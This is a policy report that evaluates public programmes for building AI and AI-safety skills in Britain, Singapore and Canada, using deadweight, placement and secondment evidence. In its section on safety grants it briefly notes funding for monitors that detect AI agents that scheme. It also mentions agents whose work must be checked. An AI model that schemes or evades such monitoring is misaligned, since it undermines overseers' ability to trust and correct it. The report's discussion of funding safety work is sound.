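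The study used difference-in-differences to compare employers in eight pilot areas with employers in Bedfordshire and Sussex, which had similar industries and labour markets but no pilot. The surveys began after the scheme had opened in the first four areas, so the baseline figures for those areas rely on what employers remembered.

Without the pilots, about 8% of eligible employers would have given staff this kind of training. The pilots raised that by an estimated 0.4 percentage points in the first group of areas and 0.7 in the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Abramovsky and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 15% of the training under the scheme would not have happened without it. A later version of the study, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011), again found no significant effect over the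 first three years.

According to HM Treasury's *Employer training pilots* (2003), a press release issued after the first year, more than 14,000 workers had benefited from training they would not otherwise have received. If the 10 to 15% estimate is right, the number was between 1,400 and 2,100. The government still took the scheme national in 2006, at an expected cost of £268 million in the first year and £437 million in the second.

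A subsidy can also change when firms train, which makes it look more effective than it is. Abramovsky and colleagues estimated an effect of plus 0.6 points when they compared the first pilot areas only with areas that were about to get the scheme. The estimate was minus 0.4 when they compared them with areas that never got it. Both numbers could be noise, but they suspect that firms in the areas about to get the scheme may have put off training until the government would pay for it.

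In the Netherlands, a 1998 law gave employers an extra tax deduction for training staff aged 40 or over. Workers just above 40 then received 15 to 20% more training than workers just below. The economists Leuven and Oosterbeek found that most of this difference arose because firms gave less training to people in their late thirties, so the gap overstates how much the deduction increased training.

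The Learning and Work Institute, a British research charity, estimates that AI could raise UK productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035, but Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, writes that the workforce lacks the skills to use AI. The institute's researchers want a Skills Tax Credit for employers, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*. A credit on all training would pay firms for courses they already buy. A credit only on increases in training would waste less money, but it would reward firms for cutting training one year and restoring it the next.

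The AI fund's deadweight was probably high, but there is no good reason to assume it matched the 85 to 90% found in the pilots. A basic vocational certificate is very different from a course in using language models, and few firms were buying AI training in 2024, so there was less training that firms would have paid for without the subsidy. But the fund required firms to find a course, fill in a form and pay half, and firms willing to do that tend to be the ones that would have trained their staff anyway.

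### When the money goes to workers instead

Two governments have tested training vouchers by handing them out at random, which gives much firmer evidence than comparing regions. The Dutch experiment gave low-skilled workers a €1,000 training voucher each. *The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2014) reports that 45% of the workers without vouchers took training over two years, and that the vouchers raised that share by almost 20 percentage points. Almost 60% of the money went to training that would have happened anyway. If a voucher costs the full €1,000 and 60% of users would have trained without it, each additional trainee costs about €2,500.

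In *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011) used a Swiss national labour survey to pick 2,437 adults at random. In January 2006 the statistical office mailed each of them a voucher worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs. Nobody told them they were in an experiment. They had six months to start a course of their choice, and only 449 (18.4%) used the voucher. Most chose something useful for work, such as a job-related course, a language or computing, and the average course lasted 42 hours.

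The vouchers raised participation in self-funded courses by 11 percentage points. Since 18.4% redeemed a voucher, about four in ten of those users would have taken a course anyway.

| Scheme | Who got the money | Effect on training | Deadweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer Training Pilots, England | Employers | Up 0.4 to 0.7 points from about 8%, not significant | 85–90% |
| Dutch vouchers | Low-skilled workers | Up almost 20 points from 45% | Almost 60% |
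| Swiss vouchers | Adults aged 20 to 60 | Up 11 points | Roughly 40% |

The middle column makes the difference between the schemes look larger than it is. The English figures are averages over every eligible employer in an area, including many that never took part, whereas the Dutch and Swiss researchers gave each person a voucher. The vouchers also did better in the deadweight column, which is a fairer comparison.

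But neither experiment showed that the extra training helped people much at work. The Dutch vouchers had no significant effect on monthly wages or on whether people changed jobs. The Swiss vouchers had no significant effect on earnings or employment a year later. *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the Swiss study, reports the same result. The Swiss estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit to those who took a course. Pay may also not reflect gains that the employer keeps. Still, these results give little reason to expect a short subsidised course to transform a workforce.

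Adults with little education were also the least likely to use the Swiss vouchers, though they seemed the most likely to benefit from a course. The evidence is mixed on whether employers cut their own training in response. The 2011 working paper found no significant substitution, but *Adult education*, a research summary by one of the study's authors, says the vouchers appear to have crowded out training paid for by firms. What Works Growth's *How to evaluate employment training* warns British policymakers about this risk. For a government that wants firms to become more capable, the risk of crowding out is the most important part of the Swiss result, because a worker can spend a voucher on a course the employer would have bought.

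Singapore subsidises both workers and employers. Since 2016, its SkillsFuture scheme has given citizens aged 25 and over a S$500 credit for approved courses, and in 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. Small and medium-sized employers can get up to 90% of the fee for many approved courses, compared with the 50% that the British fund offered. Subsidies this large need safeguards against fraud. In 2017 the agency in charge discovered that a criminal syndicate had obtained about S$40 million with forged training claims. Enrolment is almost bound to be high when courses are so heavily subsidised, so it can't be used to tell how much of the training would have happened anyway.

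### Free courses for ten million people

The British government has since moved from subsidising courses to offering them for free. AI Skills Boost, its partnership with large companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, BT and Barclays, aims to train 10 million UK workers in AI by 2030. The original target was 7.5 million, according to the *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026).

Free courses avoid much of what made the Fund fail, because firms don't have to apply for a grant or pay half the fee. Some take less than 20 minutes. But it is hard to know what they achieve. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) reports 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026, but someone who finishes five courses is counted five times. The total covers everything from introductions to machine learning engineering, and it includes training that the partner companies gave their own staff. Accenture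 and IBM would presumably have taught their employees about AI without a government campaign. DSIT won't publish a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial confidentiality.

The total has kept rising and reached 1.7 million courses by April 2026, according to Enterprise Nation, a small-business network that has joined the programme.

An MP asked in May 2026 how many individuals had taken courses through the AI Skills Hub, the programme's website, and how the department counted them. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the Hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April, but did not explain the counting method. Registered learners may not have taken a course. An earlier answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put spending on the Hub's contract at £4 million, or about £61 per registered learner, although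 the money also pays for research, outreach and business support.

Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, compares the government's new Hub with the "skills toolkit" of 2020, a website of free digital courses on which the Department for Education spent more than £1 million. Officials counted web hits as registrations, and some people were counted as having completed a course after looking at a page for three minutes. The site closed after two years. Patel also found that about 60% of the new Hub's more than 590 courses charge a fee, though nearly all the courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are free.

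DSIT's estimate of the benefits is weaker than its count of courses. DSIT assumes that training raises each worker's output by 1%, then multiplies that by average output of about £77,000 and by 10 million workers to get more than £7.5 billion a year. For a full-time employee, a 1% gain equals about two days' work a year, which is a lot to expect from a 20-minute module. DSIT calls the figure highly uncertain and says it will monitor the returns.

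### What employers say works

Skills England's *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) summarises a programme on how firms train people in practice, led by Royal Holloway, University of London, which drew on workshops, case studies and a survey of employers. Much like the Fund's applicants, employers said they were short of time, struggled to find good courses and thought much of the training too generic. The programme recommends teaching people on real tasks, during the working day, in small units that trainers keep up to date.

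Its most instructive case is Cast Consultancy, a construction consultancy that adopted an AI tool to help with complicated regulatory submissions. Staff learned to use it on live projects, with continuing help from the supplier, and were trained to interpret and validate the tool's output. A general course on prompts would have taught them much less about the errors it makes in such submissions.

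The advice is sensible and fits what is known about how people learn, but the programme did not compare firms that followed it with firms that didn't. The *Supporting case studies* rely on organisations' own accounts of their results. One of these organisations, Congregation, is a learning consultancy, and its entry cites improvements that its clients reported.

Advice of this kind takes staff time, which a free online module does not provide. BridgeAI, a programme from the government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, addresses this problem more directly. It gives firms in sectors slow to adopt AI, such as construction and agriculture, a mixture of funding, expert advice and training, and the government has committed £100 million to expanding it. An adviser can tell a builder which course is worth taking, which the Fund never did. Finding out whether that leads to more training than the builder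 would have bought alone requires an impact evaluation, because a count of the firms helped can't show it.

Meanwhile, funding for AI skills keeps growing. UKTN's *UK government launches over £200m of tech initiatives to boost AI skills* (2026) covers a June 2026 package for AI adoption and training. DSIT has at least appointed an evaluator, again Ipsos, to study the impacts and running of TechFirst, a separate £187 million skills programme for people of all ages. In December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) announced discounted software and free training from 17 technology and finance firms. Companies that sell AI tools have more reason to teach customers how to use them than when not to.

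### How much of this training is about safety?

Little of the training covers AI safety, and nearly all of what does concerns the safe use of AI tools. Applicants to the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund could name several purposes for their training. They most often named solving problems with AI (79%), while 57% named understanding the risks, 36% judging whether AI output is accurate, and 31% keeping information safe. In the smaller survey, 53% of successful firms said their training would focus on AI ethics and governance, a broad category that could include a short session on data protection.

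Before most of the employees had taken the subsidised course, 84% said they understood the potential risks of AI, but only 46% thought they could quality-assure its output. A short course can easily raise the first figure, but the second depends on practice with the firm's own documents and on somebody having time to check them.

Ipsos found one change in working routines. A managing director who already used AI confidently took some training and then introduced a code of practice for using it across the firm. That is a gain in safety capability, but one anecdote from ten interviews with successful applicants can't show how often this happened.

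AI Skills Boost has a similar emphasis. Enterprise Nation describes the training as non-technical and meant for tasks such as drafting emails, summarising meeting notes and proofreading. In a January 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister promised that it would also cover responsible and ethical use. Without a breakdown by course, outsiders cannot tell how many of the million completions taught people to check AI output.

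Developers are almost entirely missing from the Fund because its list of eligible industry codes left out computer programming. The twenty-person firm that adapts a model to summarise hospital letters would normally register under that code, so it could not have claimed anything towards teaching its engineer to test the summaries for missing drugs. The furniture retailer with the chatbot would also have been ineligible. An advertising agency could have claimed for a course on AI risk, and DSIT would have paid its share once staff had finished the course, whether or not anyone at the agency later checked any AI outputs.

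## Can public programmes produce the specialists that firms lack?

Courses under the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund most commonly lasted a week or less. It takes much longer to learn how to design a test for dangerous abilities, or how to work out why extra training has weakened a model's refusals. Governments fund several routes to these skills. A paid apprenticeship takes six to nine months, a conversion master's about a year, and a doctorate three and a half years or more. Governments can also fund safety research so that junior researchers learn on the job, or recruit people trained abroad.

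### A paid apprenticeship in Singapore

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, has trained engineers through its AI Apprenticeship Programme since 2018. According to AI Singapore's *What type of candidates are we looking for in AIAP?*, applicants must be Singapore citizens, but they can have a vocational certificate or diploma instead of a degree. They must already have intermediate skills in machine learning and Python, the programming language most AI engineers use. For the cohort that started in May 2025, AI Singapore scheduled interviews for January and offers for late February.

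That cohort was to spend three months learning AI engineering and six months on a company's problem. Another 2025 cohort had two months of training and seven on a project, and AI Singapore added three months for anyone aged 40 or over. NUS's *Information Session 2*, an advertisement from the National University of Singapore, now offers six-month and nine-month versions with a stipend of S$4,000 a month. The stipend alone therefore costs S$24,000 to S$36,000 per apprentice, before any teaching. Apprentices pay only S$817.50 towards student services and administration, according to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?*

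Companies commission many of the projects, but the apprentices work on them in AI Singapore's office, supervised by its full-time engineers. The company gets the tool it asked for and can try to hire someone who built it. The apprentice learns how to put a model into daily use, which is hard to learn in a classroom.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament that more than 400 people had been trained since 2018, or roughly 50 a year (MDDI, 2026). Over 85% took AI engineering jobs across the economy, and "the remaining 15%" joined AI Singapore. Because these shares account for everyone, they may cover only the graduates who found AI work. The university's advertisement gives a different figure of over 90% in AI roles within six months.

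Kenneth Tiong, an MP, asked how many of the 90% of graduates who found AI jobs were hired by AI Singapore itself, and asked for the figures for each cohort. MDDI referred him to its answer from the previous day, which doesn't break the figures down by cohort. If 90 of every 100 graduates find AI jobs and AI Singapore hires 15 of them, outside employers hire the other 75, which is still a good result for nine months of training.

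But these graduates are engineers who build and deploy AI, and they may not know how to make it safe. A similar six-month programme at the Singapore Institute of Technology lists AI safety in its syllabus, along with language models, AI agents and other subjects. Classes last only two months, so safety probably gets a week or two. Apprentices spend the other four months on company projects, where they learn about safety only if the company wants its tool tested.

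### A master's degree for people from other subjects

A conversion course is a master's degree for graduates of unrelated subjects. The British government began funding new ones in AI and data science in 2019, to make the specialist workforce larger and more diverse. The first phase cost £13.5 million, of which £3.5 million went on developing courses and the rest on 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each. Mellors-Bourne (2024), the phase's final evaluation, reports that the target was 2,500 graduates and that more than 7,600 students enrolled. FE News' *OfS confirms £8.1 million boost for postgraduate AI conversion courses* puts the cost of the second phase's last 818 scholarships at up to £8.1 million.

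The Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), an interim evaluation of the second phase, reports that total enrolment had reached at least 16,314. Only 2,530 scholarships went to these students, so roughly five in six enrolled without one.

It is unclear how much of this growth the government caused. Mellors-Bourne cites the rapid rise in students as evidence of a substantial effect. But British residents fell from 56% of the intake in 2020/21 to 14% two years later, so most of the growth came from overseas students. Their fees give universities a reason to open popular courses even without a grant.

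The scholarships are easier to defend. In 2023–24, women made up 41% of students on the funded courses and 33% on comparable courses outside the programme. Among British residents, 71% had previously studied a subject distant from AI, compared with 37% outside the programme. These figures show that the programme changed who studied AI, but they don't measure how many more people studied it as a result.

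In 2024–25, 1,974 eligible people applied for scholarships and universities awarded 810. A better test of whether the scholarships increased enrolment would have been to ask the more than 1,100 unsuccessful applicants whether they enrolled anyway. The Office for Students' evaluation does not model what would have happened without the scholarships, though it includes plans to analyse what students say influenced their decision.

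Graduates' later outcomes are also uncertain. Of the 265 first-phase graduates who answered a survey two months after finishing, 45% had a new job and 8% had started a doctorate. In the second phase, 239 people answered, from a year in which at least 4,250 had enrolled. Of the respondents, 29% had a new job or an offer, 12% had started a doctorate, 13% were in their old job and 46% were still looking. The fall from 45% to 29% might mean that beginners now find it harder to get work, but with so few replies it might equally reflect who chose to answer.

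Employers contributed little. Universities expected companies to fund 26 scholarships in the second phase, but companies funded only 12, and 53% of the graduates surveyed were dissatisfied with their opportunities to engage with industry. The low funding is consistent with Becker's theory of training. A master's degree in data science is very general training, so a firm has little reason to pay for it when it can wait and hire the graduate.

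### Doctorates and company projects in Belfast

The Cyber-AI Hub at Queen's University Belfast combines doctorates, master's bursaries and joint research with companies, all on the use of AI in cyber security. It runs from 2023 to 2027 with £10.4 million of public money and £4.5 million from its partners. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026), an interim process evaluation by the consultancy Steer Economic Development, covers the Hub's first three years.

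The Hub recruited 15 doctoral students on £27,000 a year, more than the usual stipend. It needed all 15 to graduate to meet its target, but two have left, so it will miss the target. The other 13 should finish by March 2027. One of the two who left took a job in the local cyber security industry, which is what the scheme wanted its graduates to do.

Some students have spent time in companies, including three months with the chipmaker Qualcomm and one month with BT. A few of the students' publications deal with attacks on machine-learning systems, which is close to safety work, but two are about antennas for 5G handsets and one is about sediment in the Mekong River. Students and their supervisors choose the topics, so doctoral funding only loosely controls what people become expert in.

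The Hub also planned 40 master's bursaries. Steer looked up the first 12 graduates on LinkedIn and found nine. Two had new employers, two were apparently still with their old ones, three had gone on to further study and two listed no employer. This sample is far too small to judge the scheme by.

The company projects went less smoothly. Four of the original eight firms left, including one that went into administration, one that was acquired, and Nvidia, whose project lead had moved on. Northern Ireland has few companies able to do research at this level, so replacements were hard to find. The Hub is supposed to create or safeguard 150 jobs, but Steer found no measurable direct job creation from the projects so far.

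Pytilia, one of the firms that stayed, shows how a company can gain expertise without anyone changing employer. It has about 50 staff and is building a tool that ranks security flaws by how much they threaten a particular business. Its engineers plan the work with Queen's academics every three weeks. Through the project they have learned to build systems that let a language model look up documents before it answers, a skill they can use on other products. The project began in November 2023, but subsidy rules and negotiations over intellectual property delayed the contract until August 2024, and a smaller firm might not have waited that long.

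### Recruiting people who are already trained

A country that needs specialists quickly can recruit them from abroad. Canada plans to spend up to C$1.7 billion over 12 years to recruit more than 1,000 leading researchers, according to a call for proposals from the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI, 2026). That is an average of up to C$1.7 million each, and the programme covers all critical fields, not just AI. The largest part, C$1 billion for research chairs, goes to institutions, so firms benefit only if the researchers later join or work with them.

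Singapore has tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Its 2022 commitment of an extra US$50 million for AI skills funded more apprenticeships and a new fellowship for early-career researchers, and MDDI reports four fellowships so far.

University courses bring in more people than either scheme. Five of the 15 doctoral students in Belfast came from Vietnam, Bangladesh or Pakistan, and most conversion students in England come from overseas. But only 32% of the non-UK nationals in the second conversion survey had found a new job or a doctoral place, compared with 53% of UK nationals. A country may gain little from training foreign specialists if local employers don't hire them.

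| Route | Time to train | Public money per person |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship, Singapore | 6 or 9 months | S$24,000–36,000 in stipends |
| Conversion master's, England | About a year full-time | £10,000 for each scholarship holder |
| Doctorate, Belfast | About three and a half years | About £95,000 in stipends |
| Recruitment from abroad, Canada | None | Up to C$1.7 million over 12 years |

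Only the Canadian figure includes teaching and equipment. None of the four routes is specifically for safety specialists, so a government that funds them is relying on some participants to specialise in safety later.

### Learning on a safety research grant

Grants for safety research train specialists more directly. A grant pays the salary of a junior researcher, who learns by working beside someone experienced for a year or two. When the grant ends, the researcher has results to show an employer and has practised choosing and defending a research question, which seems to be how people acquire research taste.

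The largest British scheme of this kind is the Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so some of the people who learn through these grants will do so outside Britain.

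Firms may apply to the Alignment Project, but only some of its funders accept them. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that a business may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain UK grants over three financial years. The institute's announcement does not give the number of firms among the 60 winners. The three projects it describes belong to a non-profit, LawZero, and to academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

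The Alignment Project can pay the full salary of an engineer at the firm that summarises hospital letters while she does research, but it does not pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the skills already. The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund did pay for training, covering half of a course fee, but it excluded firms in computer programming. To win funding from the Alignment Project, the firm would also need a convincing track record and a novel research idea, and checking summaries for missing drugs is probably not novel enough.

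The timetable makes it hard to bring in newcomers. AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, and one applicant objected that this left no time to recruit anyone. Doctoral students can work on a project but normally can't lead one, since the lead applicant must be an employee. AISI said in February 2026 that the next round would open that summer, but the project's website (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*) now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher whose contract is ending can't count on a new round opening in time, whereas a laboratory can make an offer immediately.

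AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project and is open only to universities and non-profits. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals should be for research that would not happen without the money. This condition is sensible, but AISI has to rely on applicants' own claims that they meet it.

Canada aims to train people as well as produce research. The federal government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to build a community of safety researchers (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the first ten projects received C$100,000 each for one year, and that each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. Four Canadian projects later joined the Alignment Project on up to C$165,000 a year,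 which brought the total to sixteen (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). A further cohort has eight projects.

CIFAR's October 2025 call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), requires lead researchers to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university, so firms cannot lead projects under it. But the call covers the costs of students and trainees, and CIFAR helps winners recruit postdoctoral fellows.

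Private funders have been more willing to pay organisations that test models. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, including Apollo Research, which is developing monitors to detect AI agents that scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists a university among the recipients.

Both AISI and CIFAR require reports on a project's findings and effects. They could also ask where each junior researcher was working a year later, which would take almost no effort and show how many went to firms.

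### Why a high placement rate proves little

MATS, which is funded largely by philanthropy, surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024. A little under half of those eligible replied (72 people), and 78% of them said they were working on AI alignment or control. This is higher than any result from the conversion courses, and it covers only safety work, but MATS could choose from many capable applicants who already wanted to work in the field.

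Suppose a fellowship accepts its 50 best applicants, 45 of them find safety jobs, and it advertises a placement rate of 90%. If 35 of the next 50 applicants, whom it rejected, also find safety jobs, the fellowship seems to have helped only ten people get one. Even ten is probably too high, since the accepted applicants were slightly stronger to begin with. A fairer test would choose the 50 fellows at random from the top 100 applicants and compare their placement rate with that of the other 50.

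AI Singapore's placement rate has the same weakness, because its apprentices can already program and have passed an interview. Conversion courses take more beginners, so they could have a larger effect even though their placement rate is lower.

Even a lottery would not show whether fellows take jobs that other good applicants would have filled. If safety organisations have only a few junior posts, the fellowship may give employers somewhat better recruits without increasing the number of people working on safety. It increases that number only if employers create posts when good candidates appear, or if it trains people for posts that would otherwise stay empty.

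### Do firms drain the institutions that train people?

Universities and public institutes complain that firms take their best researchers. In a small example from Steer's evaluation, some of the Belfast projects lost postdoctoral researchers and had to bring new ones up to speed. Steer notes that industry's higher salaries make such people hard to keep.

Knowledge reaches firms through the researchers they hire. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that a company can't absorb research without people who understand it, and hiring a researcher is the quickest way to get them. Skills from the Hub also reached a firm when the security company Arqit took over the team and technology of Ampliphae, one of the partners that left. Arqit then expanded the team from five people to ten. It says the skills Ampliphae developed at the Hub were a significant reason for choosing Belfast, which kept those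 skills in Northern Ireland.

Which side is right depends mostly on who leaves the university. Suppose a senior academic trains two people a year to work as specialists. If a laboratory hires one of those two, the public scheme has worked as intended. If it hires the academic instead, firms gain one expert immediately but lose two new specialists every year until the university finds a replacement, which could take a long time because the shortage is of senior people. The loss is smaller if the academic goes on training people inside the laboratory, but smaller firms and public bodies then have less chance of hiring those trainees.

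AI Singapore hires 15% of its graduates itself, and they help it run projects and expand the apprenticeship. Tiong was right that these hires make the placement rate look better, but without them the programme might have nobody to supervise the next cohort.

Public bodies also recruit from companies. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who bring knowledge of how laboratories work that no university could teach. Canada is building up employers outside the big companies by putting C$150 million into LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, and Germany is adding €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). In June 2026, Canada's three national AI institutes and its safety institute also received commitments of more than C$200 million (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and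 talent boost from AI strategy*). This funding should help Canada keep researchers who would otherwise join a laboratory. It also makes LawZero a strong competitor for the few senior people available, and a twenty-person firm is even less able to match its offers.

### When AI does the junior work

AI now writes much of the code that beginners used to write. Steer's interviewees said this had reduced demand for entry-level software recruits, and that the Hub's master's graduates faced a harder job market than the Hub's designers had expected. Their evidence was anecdotal, though Steer says a recent analysis of the UK's cyber security labour market supports it.

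The same thing could happen in safety research. An AI agent can run a set of test conversations and write up the results, a typical first task for a junior researcher. Someone still has to decide which test is worth running, notice when a result is too good to be true, and judge whether the agent did what it was told. Employers already struggle to find people with these senior skills. A programme that mainly teaches people to write working code, as AI Singapore's largely does, may therefore have to spend more of its nine months teaching them to check AI-written code.

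Senior researchers might also need fewer assistants. If each can direct a dozen AI agents, the shortage of supervisors will limit this year's research less. But today's senior researchers developed their judgement by doing junior work. When a firm gives that work to AI, it saves money but the field loses a future expert. This is a worse form of the poaching problem, because the firm now has a cheaper alternative to training anyone. It strengthens the case for publicly funded junior research posts, provided the juniors spend their time questioning results as well as producing them.

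Long programmes carry the most risk. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 will be looking for work in about 2030, when the methods in the thesis may be obsolete. A one-year research post is easier to redirect, because the supervisor can change the question as soon as AI can answer the old one.

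## Do secondments leave lasting skills in firms?

A firm that cannot hire a specialist may be able to borrow one through a secondment. This is quicker than training a beginner, and it suits skills that people learn mainly by working with someone who already has them.

In some secondments, governments lend public researchers to firms, which keep only what their own staff have learned by the time the researcher leaves. In others, governments take in people from firms, who bring their new knowledge back if they return. Economists have studied both arrangements, but they measured research spending, sales and grant income rather than skills. Nobody has measured the effect of either arrangement in AI safety.

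### Public scientists on loan to small firms

Since 2003, Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR) has lent scientists and engineers to local companies under a programme called T-Up. Secondments can last up to two years, but about 90% of projects last a year or less. The visitor works on something the firm wants to make or improve, such as a water heater, a medical device or a mobile robot, and shares technical knowledge with its staff. Another agency, Enterprise Singapore, pays up to 70% of the allowable costs for smaller firms and up to 30% for large ones, with a limit of S$250,000 per project.

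The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of A\*STAR's Technology for Enterprise Capability Upgrading (T-Up) Programme*, published in February 2025, compares participants with similar firms that did not take part. Few AI skills schemes have been evaluated this way. The evaluation starts with the 161 firms that first joined between 2011 and 2018, about 20 a year. About 45% had fewer than ten staff, and 40% had annual revenue below S$1 million. It stops at the 2018 intake because its data end in 2020 and research takes time to produce results.

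T-Up firms differed too much from other firms in Singapore for a simple comparison. The average T-Up firm had 68 employees and spent about S$223,000 a year on research and development (R&D), while the average for other firms was 20 employees and S$45,000. A third of T-Up firms were manufacturers, compared with 6% of the others.

The economists therefore used coarsened exact matching to find non-participants that resembled the T-Up firms. This method sorts firms into broad bands for characteristics such as age, R&D spending, number of employees and sector, then compares each participant only with firms in the same band on every characteristic. The economists matched each year's intake separately, using figures from the year before the project began. After matching, both groups averaged about 33 or 34 employees and had the same share of manufacturers, but the T-Up firms still spent somewhat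 more on R&D (S$188,000 against S$156,000) and produced less per worker.

Matching also narrowed the group of firms that the results describe. The average T-Up firm had 68 employees before matching and 33 after it, so some of the largest participants must have dropped out of the sample because they had no counterpart. The estimates are therefore about small firms, which makes them useful to anyone thinking about a twenty-person AI company.

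The economists' last step was a staggered difference-in-differences analysis, which compares each intake only with its own matched non-participants and then averages the results by the number of years since the project began. They used the staggered version because T-Up firms joined in eight different years, and the usual method uses firms that joined early as part of the comparison for firms that joined late. If the early firms are still growing because of the scheme, that comparison makes the scheme look less effective than it is. Each figure in the table below is the change at T-Up firms since 2009, relative to the change at matched firms.

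| Change since 2009, relative to matched firms | One to three years before joining | Year of joining to three years after | Significant afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | −43.2% | +65.4% | Only at the 10% level |
| Chance of doing any R&D | −4.3 points | +8.4 points | At 5% |
| Revenue from commercialised R&D | +24.5% | +63.5% | Only at 10% |
| Total revenue | +16.0% | +44.3% | At 1% |
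| Employment | +5.5% | +21.9% | At 1% |
| Value added per worker | +6.6% | +0.1% | No |
| Average local wages | +4.4% | +5.3% | No |
| Chance of filing a patent | +0.5 points | +1.0 point | No |

The results for revenue and employment are significant at the 1% level, which means that results at least this strong would appear less than once in a hundred times if the scheme had no effect. The much-quoted 65.4% rise in R&D spending is significant only at the loosest of the three levels, so the true effect could plausibly be far smaller.

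T-Up firms seem to have grown without becoming more productive. They sold more and hired more people, but value added per worker did not rise. They also did not pay noticeably more or file more patents. This may disappoint taxpayers, who paid for most of the visitor's time, but a small firm may need more than a few years to turn research into higher productivity.

Averaged over the year of joining and the next five years, firms' R&D spending was 73.2% higher, which is significant at the 5% level. The average without the last two years was 65.4%, so the estimate for those two years must have been roughly 90%. Nearly all the visitors had left by then, so the firms were apparently still doing research without them. However, only firms that joined by 2016 could contribute to the fourth year, and only those that joined by 2015 to the fifth.

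### Why the true effect is probably smaller

None of the estimates for the years before joining was statistically significant, which the ministry's economists take as evidence that the two groups were on similar paths. But with at most 161 participants, the test could easily miss a large difference. By the time the T-Up firms joined, their revenue had risen 16% relative to matched firms since 2009. If that rise was real, only about 28 of the 44 percentage points appeared after they joined.

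R&D spending moved the other way. Between 2009 and the year before joining, T-Up firms' spending fell by 43% relative to their matches, though it was still slightly higher in that final year. If the scheme reversed a real decline, it helped these firms even more than the headline figure suggests. But they might instead have postponed a project and asked for a scientist when they were about to restart it anyway. The data don't show which explanation is right.

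A deeper weakness of matching is that it can only use what the statistics record. Imagine two firms that make medical devices, with the same age, staff, sales and research budget. One has just signed a contract with a distributor and needs a working prototype within a year, so it applies for T-Up. The other has no such plans. Matching would pair these firms, and the difference-in-differences estimate of the visiting scientist's effect would then include growth that the contract would have brought anyway. The programme also aims to help "promising" firms, and whatever makes a firm look promising to officials may not appear in its accounts.

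The economists tried several other specifications, including one that controlled for other government grants, and got similar results. None of these checks accounts for firms' plans. Comparing participants with firms that applied and were turned down would partly solve this problem, and choosing participants by lottery from suitable applicants would almost eliminate it.

When the economists excluded the visiting researchers, the increase in employment fell only slightly, to 18.4%. They report no similar adjustment for R&D spending, so some of its early rise may be the firm's own share of the project's cost.

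Other studies point in the same direction but are weaker. *Technology upgrading of Small-and-Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) through a manpower secondment strategy* (Ho, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) used case studies and two surveys of T-Up firms, from 2005 and 2012, and found gains in technological capability, innovation and growth. The Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its review of this work, reports that the secondments raised the share of sales from new products by 3.2% and improved firms' capacity to learn. It also cites a German survey in which most firms that had hosted public scientists went on to do follow-up projects. But firms that enjoyed a subsidised visit are likely to speak well of it, and firms that already want to do more research are the most likely to host a scientist.

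T-Up probably helped small firms do more research, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Singapore's government has treated those figures as settled. In September 2025 an MP, He Ting Ru, asked how it judged A\*STAR's value to local firms beyond patents, publications and licensing revenue. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on assessing A\*STAR's industrial value-add to local enterprises* (2025) cites 44% higher revenue and 22% higher employment, but doesn't mention that productivity was unchanged. The indicators it lists include the number of researchers sent out, which was more than 300 over five years, to 177 firms. That number measures activity and would include any researchers who taught nobody anything.

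### AI engineers on loan

All the firms in the evaluation joined before large language models became widespread. The ministry's economists note that more recent projects have involved start-ups in AI, biomedicine and other advanced technologies, which their results do not cover. A finding about injection moulding in 2014 may not hold for a firm adapting a foundation model in 2026. AI tools change faster, so what a visitor teaches may go out of date sooner. But the habit of testing every new version against known answers should last, whichever model the firm uses.

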